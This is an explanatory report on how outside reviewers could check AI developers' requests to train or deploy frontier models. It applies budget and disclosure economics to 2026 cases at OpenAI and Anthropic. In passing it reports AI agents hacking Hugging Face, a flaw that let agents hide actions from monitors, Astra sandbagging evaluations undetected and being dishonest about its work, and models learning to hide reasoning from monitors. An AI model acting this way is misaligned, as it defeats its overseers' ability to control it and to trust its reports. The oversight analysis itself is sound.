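# Independent review of AI developers' requests for compute and deployment when the developer holds most of the information

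## Who makes the request, who reviews it and who knows what

Before a company trains or releases an advanced AI model, someone has to approve it. In an independent review, people outside the company check its case for going ahead. The company is the requester, and it asks for computing power or for permission to continue training or deploy a model. The reviewer checks the request, and the decision-maker can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. A drug regulator does both of those jobs, but in AI different people usually do them, and the decision-maker usually works for the requester. The requester also has most of the information a reviewer would want. The information gap is the difference between what the requester knows and what the reviewer can find out.

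In August 2026, OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July, and that early evidence suggested its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's risk rules. OpenAI said it would first run smaller experiments to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", alignment meaning that a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI therefore made the request and set the condition for granting it, and would both gather the evidence and judge whether it was good enough.

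The table lists what an outsider would have needed to check that judgement. Several rows adapt a checklist that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, put to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and later printed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A checkpoint is a copy of the model that the developer saves partway through training.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Who knows it |
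|---|---|
| How much computing the run has used and will use | The developer's training team |
| What the graders rewarded, and whether any of them scored the model's written reasoning | The training team, though perhaps no single person in it |
| Whether earlier checkpoints did badly on tests on purpose, or tried to get out of their test environment | The developer, as far as its monitoring caught it |
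| How often the monitoring misses bad behaviour | The developer, in part: it can only test for misbehaviour it has thought of |
| Whether the sandbox, the sealed environment the model trains in, will hold | The security team, in part |
| What a delay would cost | The developer's management |
| How capable the model will be at the end, and whether it will behave | Nobody |

### Four kinds of request

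Developers ask for compute and for permission to continue a training run, deploy a model internally or release it publicly. In the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, nearly everyone who could refuse such a request at the end of 2026 worked for the developer making it.

Training compute is the total calculation chips perform to train a model, and developers keep increasing it because more compute has generally produced more capable models. No outside body in the United States approves a private developer's compute. A lender or chip supplier can refuse a developer's request, but it does so for commercial reasons.

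The nearest existing arrangement is export control. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule on renting advanced chips remotely, which it presented as a way to stop customers from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give entities with ties to China or other listed countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), far fewer than a frontier training run uses. The rule shows that a government can license compute above a set amount, but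 this licence depends almost entirely on who the customer is, and an American developer training its own models at home does not need one. The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that the government had never enforced.

The most developed procedure for deciding whether a training run continues is one that OpenAI wrote for itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally amounting to a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). According to the summary in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the case, and each should be able to veto the run. These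 individual vetoes are a real check, although everyone who holds one would still be an OpenAI manager.

In practice, too, companies decided alone that autumn whether to pause or delay training. After a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, then restarted it on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's statement about the restart to 23 October, three weeks later. Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei, the chief executive, said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with progress by January. These decisions were costly, and there is no reason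 to think they were insincere.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Typically, the model writes the company's code or runs its experiments. Outsiders are least likely to hear about this kind of request, because internal use doesn't produce the users, complaints and press coverage that a public release does. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist. The Californian and New York laws cover internal use, but they leave the trigger word "extensively" undefined and require only summaries of risk, not the test data behind them.

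OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it is released to the public. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations on safeguards, top management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. *Managing frontier AI risk* says only that the advisory group "may" review the determinations made at each stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet the company's legal duties, covers internal deployment only "in some cases".

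State attorneys general provide one form of outside oversight. When OpenAI restructured, they secured commitments from it about safety and security decisions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes as the narrow domain in which the nonprofit kept total control. The attorneys general can hold the nonprofit to those commitments after a decision, but this is much weaker than having a say before it.

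Public release is the stage at which an outside body has refused a developer, and the refusal came after the model was out. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, which the public could already use, and to the more restricted Mythos 5. It also required an export licence before any foreign person could use either. Access stayed off for nearly three weeks, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Montti's *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the security concerns from the start. Anthropic maintained that the department had misunderstood a possible "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. If Anthropic was right, the department used a very blunt power on the basis of bad information. A reviewer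 with access to the model might have settled the technical point before the department ordered the suspension.

Without an outside reviewer, any refusal has to come from the developer itself. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead on tasks without asking.

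These arrangements may change. New York began registering large developers in November, and *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (AI Policy Daily, 2026) lists their duties as registering, publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours, none of which requires them to ask permission. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for federal legislation. According to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026), they include mandatory risk assessments before training or internal deployment and government authority to block unsafe models. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a more drastic bill that would make developers get a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and open their data centres to it. Neither proposal is law. On 30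 November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described American AI legislation as largely stalled, though the Democrats who take over Congress in January have promised to act. A day later, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still listed the power to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models among the things outside groups were asking for.

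### Three parts of the information gap

The information gap between requester and reviewer has at least three parts, and more disclosure alone would not close it. The requester knows some facts and withholds them. Other facts can be interpreted only with skills that the requester alone has. Nobody, including the requester, has yet established a third group of facts. A reviewer can ask a question, demand a calculation or commission a rival analysis, in which people independent of the requester study the same question separately. Each of these suits a different part of the gap.

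Reviewers need to ask about the facts a developer withholds, even when it has good reasons for withholding them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety details are legitimately confidential, and argue that outsiders need private access to them for that reason. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model that loses reward for suspicious-looking reasoning may learn not to write it down, which would hide it from anyone monitoring the text. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. No outsider could have worked this out from public material. An answer can be wrong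 without any deceit, and METR attributed this one to miscommunication inside the company. Reviewers may need to ask follow-up questions, as METR did, because a first answer reflects only what the person answering believes or is willing to say.

When a fact takes the requester's skill to interpret, the answer alone is of little use to a reviewer. Anthropic argued in part that Claude Opus 4 could not be dramatically more capable than the model before it, and supported this with an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the amount of computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. In effect, this multiplies the raw compute by a factor for better methods. In a hypothetical case, if a run uses 3 times the compute of the last one and better methods make each unit worth 4 times as much, effective compute has grown 12-fold. If the true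 factor for methods is 8, it has grown 24-fold. The developer can read the 3 off its records, but the 4 is an estimate, and a reviewer who is told only "12" cannot tell how much the figure depends on that estimate.

Requiring the developer to show its calculation reveals that input. Anthropic gave METR some of its method and later explained how it had estimated the multipliers. METR could follow the calculation but could not run it or directly verify the results.

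InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published perplexity figures, which measure how well its models predict the next piece of text, come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI nevertheless wants perplexity to help set the industry's capability limits.

Neither tool helps much with a fact that nobody has established. OpenAI could not have told a questioner about a gap in its monitoring that it had not found, and a reviewer would have had nothing to calculate from. Someone has to inspect the systems to find such gaps. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, did so in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that one of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the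 monitors. OpenAI replied that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified the patches, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for this.

### Criticising the developer's case or building another

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic was more limited. METR called it an external critique, in which the developer sets out its argument and evidence and outsiders look for faults, rather than a holistic assessment, in which outsiders build their own case for risk or safety. Anthropic had described nine ways its models might sabotage something important and had argued that each contributed little risk. METR graded these claims on the information behind them, the rigour of the reasoning and whether METR agreed with them.

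METR's review worked well as a critique. An earlier version listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed things in between. The main remaining disagreement was about whether Opus 4 could reason towards bad ends "instinctually", without writing anything a monitor would catch. METR thought this was possible in theory but unlikely given the model's limited abilities, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. Opus 4 was already in use, so no release depended on the answer. The review visibly changed the text of Anthropic's report and may have affected later training, since Anthropic suggested steps to reduce the pressure on its models' reasoning in future.

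A critique takes fewer resources than a full assessment and makes good use of what the developer knows. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the question. Anthropic's report, for instance, left out the risk that a model helps novices make biological weapons, so METR's agreement with the report does not cover that risk. An independent assessment could start from different threats, but it would need more staff and more access, and its reviewers would start with less information.

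Neither approach yet works when the developer sets out to mislead the reviewer. METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith and that its methods would fail against a developer trying to game the review. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible.

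## Why a better-informed requester can get too much, and when checking stops it

Economists have studied this problem in government budgets, where an agency asks a legislature for money and only the agency knows what its services cost. William Niskanen outlined the best-known model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and developed it into a full theory in his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. In the book, he concluded that most bureaus are too large, grow too fast and exploit their sponsor, the body that pays for them. A simple numerical example can illustrate the argument and help separate the harm caused by hidden information from the harm caused by how a bureau presents its request.

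### An offer the sponsor can only accept or refuse

Niskanen assumed that a bureau is the only supplier of its service, that it alone knows its costs, and that it asks for a total budget in return for a total quantity. The sponsor has to take the whole package or go without, so it will accept any package worth at least what it pays.

Suppose q units of the service are worth 10q − q² to the sponsor and cost the bureau 2 each. The fourth unit adds 3 and the fifth adds only 1, so the sponsor's best quantity is 4. Four units are worth 24 and cost 8, which leaves the sponsor 16 better off if it pays only the cost. Eight units are worth 16 and cost 16, so the sponsor would be no worse off approving them than refusing them. A bureau that wanted to be as big as possible could therefore win approval for twice the best quantity.

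Niskanen's bureaucrat has a slightly different aim, which is to get the largest budget. The most the sponsor would pay is 25, for 5 units. Those units cost 10, so the bureau has 15 left to spend on extra staff or anything else it likes. Niskanen called this "fat". He warned that an analyst looking for it should expect no cooperation, because the bureau "has no incentive to either know or reveal its minimum cost function". In his 1968 numerical example, the bureau produces about two-thirds more than competing firms would, and consumers lose their entire gain from the service.

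Friedman concludes in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that a bureau wants a larger surplus, meaning the gap between its budget and the lowest cost of doing what it promised, rather than a larger budget for its own sake. The paper imagines one bureaucrat with $10 million who must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, and another with $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be the second, whose surplus is $1 million instead of $100,000.

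Niskanen had already moved partly in this direction. In the most common case, the bureaus in his original model produced too much but without waste. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) recounts that this feature clearly troubled him during a seminar he taught. In 1975, drawing on a critique by Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, he revised the model so that bureaucrats cared about income and perks, which depended on both the bureau's output and its surplus.

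A bureau that wants only the surplus would offer 4 units for a budget of 24. That is the right quantity, but the sponsor gains nothing because the bureau keeps the entire gain of 16. A reviewer who asked only whether the quantity was reasonable would approve this offer.

### Sponsors that set the terms

Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that Niskanen's legislature tells the bureau the most it would pay for every quantity and then lets the bureau choose, although real legislatures make the final budget decision themselves. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, argued that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can charge its sponsor the full value of every unit, which economists call perfect price discrimination.

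Miller and Moe kept Niskanen's assumptions that the bureau wants a bigger budget and keeps its costs secret, but they changed the procedure. In their model, the sponsor is a legislative committee that pays a flat price per unit and decides how many units to buy. The outcome depends on whether the committee or the bureau must state its terms first.

If the committee reveals its demand, the bureau can work out which false price would bring it the biggest budget. In the example, that price is 5, at which the committee buys 2.5 units, so the bureau claims that each unit costs 5 when it really costs 2. If the committee keeps its demand to itself and makes the bureau quote first, exaggerating is risky because too high a price might shrink the budget. Miller and Moe show that the bureau then does best by reporting its true average cost. The committee buys 4 units at 2 each and keeps the whole gain.

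| Arrangement | Quantity | Budget | True cost | Sponsor's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package offer, bureau wants the largest output | 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Package offer, bureau wants the largest budget | 5 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Package offer, bureau wants the largest surplus | 4 | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| Price per unit, sponsor reveals its demand | 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Price per unit, sponsor conceals its demand | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

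The bureau knows more than the sponsor in every row, yet the sponsor's gain ranges from nothing to the maximum, so the information gap alone doesn't determine the outcome. Miller and Moe admitted that the conditions for their best case are unrealistic, partly because a committee's past decisions gradually reveal what it wants. They also pointed to budgeting research that had found appropriations committees to be frugal, which fits poorly with Niskanen's account. Niskanen said that his claims would be hard to test. These are arguments about what can happen, and they don't include estimates of how much real agencies overcharge.

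An AI developer makes something like a package offer when it asks for approval of a single training run of fixed size. A reviewer can weaken the offer by asking what a run half as large would achieve and what risks it would carry. Competition helps for the same reason. Miller and Moe expected bidding between rival suppliers to reveal information about true costs, and rival analyses can similarly inform a reviewer.

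Concealing demand is harder to copy. A reviewer could come closest by not telling the developer how much risk is acceptable, so that the developer couldn't distort its estimate to fall just under the limit. But developers reasonably want to know the rules before they spend heavily on a run, and at present they mostly write those rules themselves. A reviewer could more easily keep secret which claims it will check.

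Miller and Moe reached a less comforting result for committees that value the service more than the legislature does. Committees might be biased this way if members sought seats on the ones that fund what they care about. In the extreme case, when the committee reveals its demand, the results are exactly the same as Niskanen's. The bureau gets its 5 units and its budget of 25, and the legislature as a whole gains nothing. The committee is content because it pays the same share of the bill as everyone else but values the service far more. A developer's managers are in a similar position when they approve their own company's training run, since they share in the rewards while much of the risk falls on outsiders.

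The budget models also contain a safeguard that is missing in the AI case. Niskanen's bureau has to pay its costs out of its budget, so it can't go beyond 8 units. Suppose instead that the 2 per unit is harm to the public, which the developer doesn't bear. If the developer convinces a decision-maker that the harm is zero, the decision-maker will accept anything up to 10 units. At 10 units the benefits have fallen to zero and the harm is 20, so the public is worse off than it would have been with no run. Niskanen's model rules out that outcome.

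### When checking deters a false claim

A sponsor can also check what the requester tells it. *Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority* (Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, 1985) added monitoring to the budget model. In the model, a bureau will, under some plausible conditions, overstate the costs of its programmes and, less obviously, understate their benefits. Politicians expect this and monitor the bureau. Even imperfect monitoring reduces the deception, whether or not the legislature conceals its demand. If the bureau's chief dislikes risk, making the penalty or the legislature's demand harder to predict also helps.

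To work out how much checking is enough, suppose a requester gains G if a false claim gets past the reviewer. The reviewer checks the claim with probability p, and a check exposes the falsehood with probability d, the detection rate, so the reviewer catches the requester with probability p × d. A requester who is caught loses the gain and also pays a penalty P.

On average, lying brings in (1 − pd) × G and costs pd × P. An honest requester gains and loses nothing. Honesty therefore pays when

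p × d × (P + G) ≥ G.

If G = 100 and P = 300, the reviewer has to catch at least a quarter of false claims. That means checking half of all claims if a check finds the fault half the time, and about 83% of them if it finds the fault 30% of the time. Below a detection rate of 25%, no amount of checking is enough. At 20%, a requester who knows that the reviewer will check every claim still gains 20 on average by lying.

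A reviewer with weak methods therefore won't deter anyone by adding staff to do the same kind of check. The reviewer needs either a better way of finding faults or a heavier penalty, which must be at least 400 at a 20% detection rate. A second reviewer can help if the two miss different faults. Two independent checks that each find 20% of faults will together find 36%, and the reviewers then need to check only about 70% of claims. But if both reviewers rely on the same figures from the developer, they will probably miss the same faults, and the second will add very little.

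METR admits that its methods would fail against a developer gaming the review, which amounts to a detection rate near zero for competent, deliberate deception. At that rate, a review like this cannot deter such deception, although it can still catch honest mistakes, as it did at Anthropic.

Bendor and colleagues found that even imperfect monitoring reduces deception, but under this condition weak monitoring seems to achieve nothing. The results may differ because the simple condition allows the requester only one lie of a fixed size. If a requester can choose how far to exaggerate, and larger exaggerations are easier to spot, then a weak reviewer can still make it exaggerate less.

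The formula also assumes, optimistically, that a requester loses G when the reviewer catches a false claim. Outside reviewers of AI developers usually can't refuse a request. If the training run goes ahead regardless, the developer keeps its 100 and risks only the penalty, so honesty pays when p × d × P ≥ G. With a penalty of 300, the reviewer now has to catch a third of false claims, up from a quarter. With a penalty below 100, even a reviewer who catches every false claim can't deter them. Bad publicity might amount to a penalty of 100 or more, but it might well be less.

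The opposite case appears in Banks's *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing* (1989), where the legislature can take back the gain but charges no penalty. The legislature can accept an agency's budget request, reject it, or pay for an audit and then impose a budget equal to the true cost. (Banks compares this with a second procedure in which the legislature can make a counter-offer.) An audited agency that padded its request loses only the padding, so P is zero and the condition becomes p × d ≥ 1. The audit alone therefore deters padding only if it is certain to happen and never misses. The same is true of a reviewer who only makes a developer correct its errors. The corrections are useful, but the developer loses nothing by submitting an inflated request first.

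A reviewer who decides case by case whether to check will stop checking once requesters become honest, and requesters who notice will go back to lying. For example, if a check costs 10, finds half of all false claims, and saves the public 200 whenever it finds one, checking is worth the cost only when more than 10% of claims are false. Fixing the rate of checking in advance, by law or contract, prevents this cycle, but the reviewer must then keep to that rate through years in which the checks find nothing, which is hard to defend to whoever pays for them.

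Reviewers also have to decide which claims to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied agreements in which only one party knows an outcome and the other can learn it only if someone pays for verification. His analysis offers an explanation for ordinary debt, in which the lender saves money by checking the books only when a borrower claims to be unable to repay in full, because a borrower could profit from making that claim falsely.

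An AI developer gains by reporting that the risk is low. A reviewer following Townsend's logic would therefore accept a developer's warnings about its own model mostly on trust and concentrate on checking its reassurances. This makes verification more expensive in AI review than in lending. Lenders seldom need to verify anything because most borrowers repay, whereas a developer asking to go ahead will nearly always report that the risk is acceptable.

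### What a reviewer can learn from silence

Checking may be unnecessary if requesters have good reason to volunteer what they know. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both argued that sellers often do. In Milgrom's version, buyers assume that anything a seller withholds about a product is unfavourable to it. The argument holds only if the seller can stay silent but can't lie, perhaps because buyers can verify whatever the seller discloses.

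Suppose a developer has tested its model and holds a safety grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely. It can publish the grade or say nothing, and it wants the reviewer to think as well of the model as possible. If the reviewer at first treats silence as an average grade, 3, developers with a 4 or a 5 will publish to avoid being underrated. The developers still silent then have a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so those with a 3 publish as well. The remaining grades, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so developers with a 2 also publish. Only developers with a 1 have any reason to stay silent, so the reviewer can infer that a silent developer has a 1.

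If this worked in practice, a reviewer would need hardly any powers. It would only have to assume the worst about anything a developer's report left out, and developers would supply the missing information.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the idea in a laboratory. One participant, the sender, held private information and chose whether to disclose it. Another, the receiver, then had to act on what the sender disclosed or left out. Participants played at computer terminals without talking, and their cash earnings depended on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance. The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed, to see whether senders expected receivers to be gullible.

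Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average those expectations were right. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing, unless they had repeated feedback.

A simple game is limited evidence about expert reviewers, because a professional safety reviewer should be more suspicious than someone meeting the problem for the first time. But players can improve if they repeatedly find out what the other player withheld, and that condition is worrying for AI. A reviewer who never learns what a developer left out can't improve this way, and may go on being too generous for years.

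Even a perfectly sceptical reviewer can't be sure what a requester's silence means if the requester might have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, that would move the share price without affecting what the firm later earns. His answer starts from the possibility that the manager doesn't have the information. Investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who never made a forecast, so they can't conclude from silence that the forecast is bad.

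The effect is large in the grading example. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer never ran the test. Silence might then come from an untested model, whose expected grade is 3, or from a tested one with a bad result. Developers with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent, and only those with a 3 or more publish. The average grade behind silence is then about 2.6, so even a fully rational reviewer who makes no mistake gives the developer with the worst possible grade credit for a 2.6.

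If the chance that the developer never ran the test falls to one in ten, the reviewer rates a silent developer at only about 1.7. Developers with a 2 now publish, and only those with a 1 hide their result. This is a good reason to ask which tests a developer ran before asking for the results, because a developer that has listed a test can't hide a bad result by letting the reviewer think the test was never run. A reviewer who can order a test does better still.

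A requester can also hide bad results when tests are sometimes inconclusive. In Hummel, Morgan and Stocken's *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller tests a product and occasionally gets an inconclusive result. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or no finding. Some information always stays hidden in their model. AI tests seem especially open to this, because a model may do badly on a test of dangerous abilities either because it lacks them or because it is underperforming on purpose. A developer could call an unwelcome result inconclusive without obviously lying. A reviewer therefore needs to see the inconclusive results as well as the clear ones, and preferably the developer's reasons for calling them inconclusive.

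Some developers also have decent reasons for saying nothing, since publishing a result may reveal a trade secret or help an attacker. In the grading example, if publishing harms a developer as much as losing one grade would, developers with a 3 gain nothing by publishing, so they stay silent along with those with a 1 or 2. Giving reviewers confidential access reduces that harm, so it should make any remaining silence more suspicious.

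### When the developer does not know either

In all of these arguments, the requester has some private knowledge that it could report truthfully. Developers often have such knowledge, but they too are guessing about many of the most important questions.

Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure was mistaken, and METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication. A penalty for lying would not have prevented it, but a reason to check more carefully before answering might have helped.

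The deterrence condition can be extended to cover this if the penalty applies to any false claim, even one the developer believed. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its claim is wrong, and finding out would cost 5. G and P are still 100 and 300. If the reviewer catches exactly a quarter of false claims, the developer gains nothing on average from making a false claim, knowingly or not, but it also loses nothing, so it has no reason to investigate. For the investigation to be worth 5, the reviewer has to catch 37.5% of false claims. If a check detects a false claim half the time, the reviewer has to check three-quarters of claims, compared with half to deter a deliberate lie.

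A penalty only for deliberate lies works worse than this. It gives developers a reason to stay ignorant, since a developer that never investigates can't knowingly say anything false. Niskanen's remark that a bureau has no incentive to *know* its costs applies here quite directly. But penalising honest errors would probably lead developers to make vaguer claims, which are harder to prove false.

The disclosure argument has a similar weakness, because the grading example left it to chance whether the developer had a test result, when in reality the developer decides whether to run the test. Suppose the law requires the developer to publish every result it has, and the reviewer approves any model with an expected grade of at least 3. An untested model has an expected grade of exactly 3, so it always passes, but a tested model passes only three times in five. The developer therefore has a reason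 not to test, and the strict disclosure rule leads to less information than before. The reviewer can prevent this by treating a missing test as a failed one. That would be harsh on a developer when no good test exists, which may be common for the most dangerous abilities.

Townsend's lender can pay to verify the borrower's outcome because that outcome already exists. But when a developer asks to start a training run, there is no finished model yet, so no one can verify how capable or well behaved it will be. A reviewer can check the forecast, the method behind it and the developer's record with earlier forecasts. It can also ask the developer to split the request into stages and come back partway through the run, when there is a checkpoint to test. Staged approval also weakens the take-it-or-leave-it offer, because the decision-maker can approve part of the run without accepting all of it.

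## The written case for a training run or a release

A reviewer who wants to approve a run in stages needs a document to check at each stage. In safety-critical industries that document is often a safety case. A safety case applies only to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), so a good argument for training a model in a sealed environment does not justify letting customers use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to training, proposing that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

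In some early sketches of AI safety cases, Anthropic wrote that a case should be clear enough for others to check and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying the system causes a catastrophe. A full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. In its more modest guidelines of 28 September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are harder to write rigorously for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

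According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. They therefore don't cover the case for using a model inside the company or releasing it.

### The evidence OpenAI wants on paper

Part of the evidence concerns what training has taught the model. A model that cheats on a task and still scores well learns to cheat, so OpenAI wants staff and AI agents to search the training data for loopholes and adjust the graders to penalise models that exploit them. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning. METR raised this problem with Anthropic in 2025. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block the run. A reviewer would want those thresholds in writing before the run starts, because a team that sets them later can pick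 numbers its model has already met.

On containment, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from the training run to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch, such as a stored copy of web pages. Using recent checkpoints makes sense because a sandbox that contains last year's model may not contain a stronger one. The test still lags behind the run, because the finished model will probably be more capable than any checkpoint the team had when it wrote the case.

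Monitoring is meant to catch what the other safeguards miss. The guidelines call for high recall (catching nearly all bad actions, even if that causes false alarms) and unalterable records of what agents did. Those records may be the most useful part for an outsider, who could check them months later without relying on anyone's memory. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company was already using in August. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

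OpenAI presents its safeguards as layers, so that if one fails another can prevent the harm. Suppose the sandbox fails to stop one escape attempt in ten and the monitors miss one in ten. If the failures are unrelated, one attempt in a hundred gets past both. But a model skilled enough to break out may also be skilled at hiding it, in which case close to one in ten could get past both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating in its reasoning, and when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. The overview also reports that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. A safety case that relied on both test scores and monitoring would still need to address the possibility that one ability defeats both.

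The guidelines are also mostly a list of good practices, and a team could follow all of them without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. thezvi thought the list was a large improvement but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted a model's attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. That seems right, because blocked attempts are some of the best evidence a reviewer could have of what the model tries to do.

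### How the document reaches a decision

Before the managers decide, the guidelines call for dissents written as "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. Someone from another team is better placed to write one than the people who want the run to go ahead, but that person still works for OpenAI. Around the start of October the company dismissed three safety researchers, who then warned in an open letter that this could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's reply that they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is fairer, but even if OpenAI's is, an employee asked to write the case against a costly run may think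 about those dismissals.

The case then goes to the managers who hold vetoes, such as the research lead or a vice-president. According to IT之家, the managers in charge of the run should also be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and the response to any incident. That gives them a reason to take the document seriously, but it could also lead them to leave weaknesses out of it if the company rewards managers for having no problems rather than for finding them. thezvi would extend vetoes to the board and to technical staff so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

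The guidelines also provide for audits. An auditor can test a safety case only with access to the material behind it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the four outside assessors OpenAI signed in November can get checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them.

An alert can stop a training run even after it has been approved. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they couldn't, they were to pause the activity. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, but the burden of proof was on the people who wanted to keep going. The September guidelines add an automatic pause if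 nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, though this doesn't help if an engineer acknowledges the alert but misjudges it. By November, OpenAI also had a central control that could stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家.

OpenAI's account of 18 November describes training as part of a longer sequence. In the research stage, OpenAI keeps models off the live internet and relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, because it is less certain of their alignment. In internal deployment, employees can connect the model to the internet and to the company's code and internal messages, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model behaving well. External deployment widens access again. The safety review before each move therefore needs different evidence, because a strong sandbox offers no protection once the model has left it. For Astra, OpenAI added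 an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

| Step | Who acts | Anyone from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case for a training run | Managers in charge of the run | No |
| Dissent | OpenAI staff | No |
| Approval or veto | Research lead or vice-president, head of safety, chief scientist | No |
| Audit | Auditors | Possible, and four outside groups have had agreements since November |
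| Pause after an alert | Automatic system and staff on call | No |
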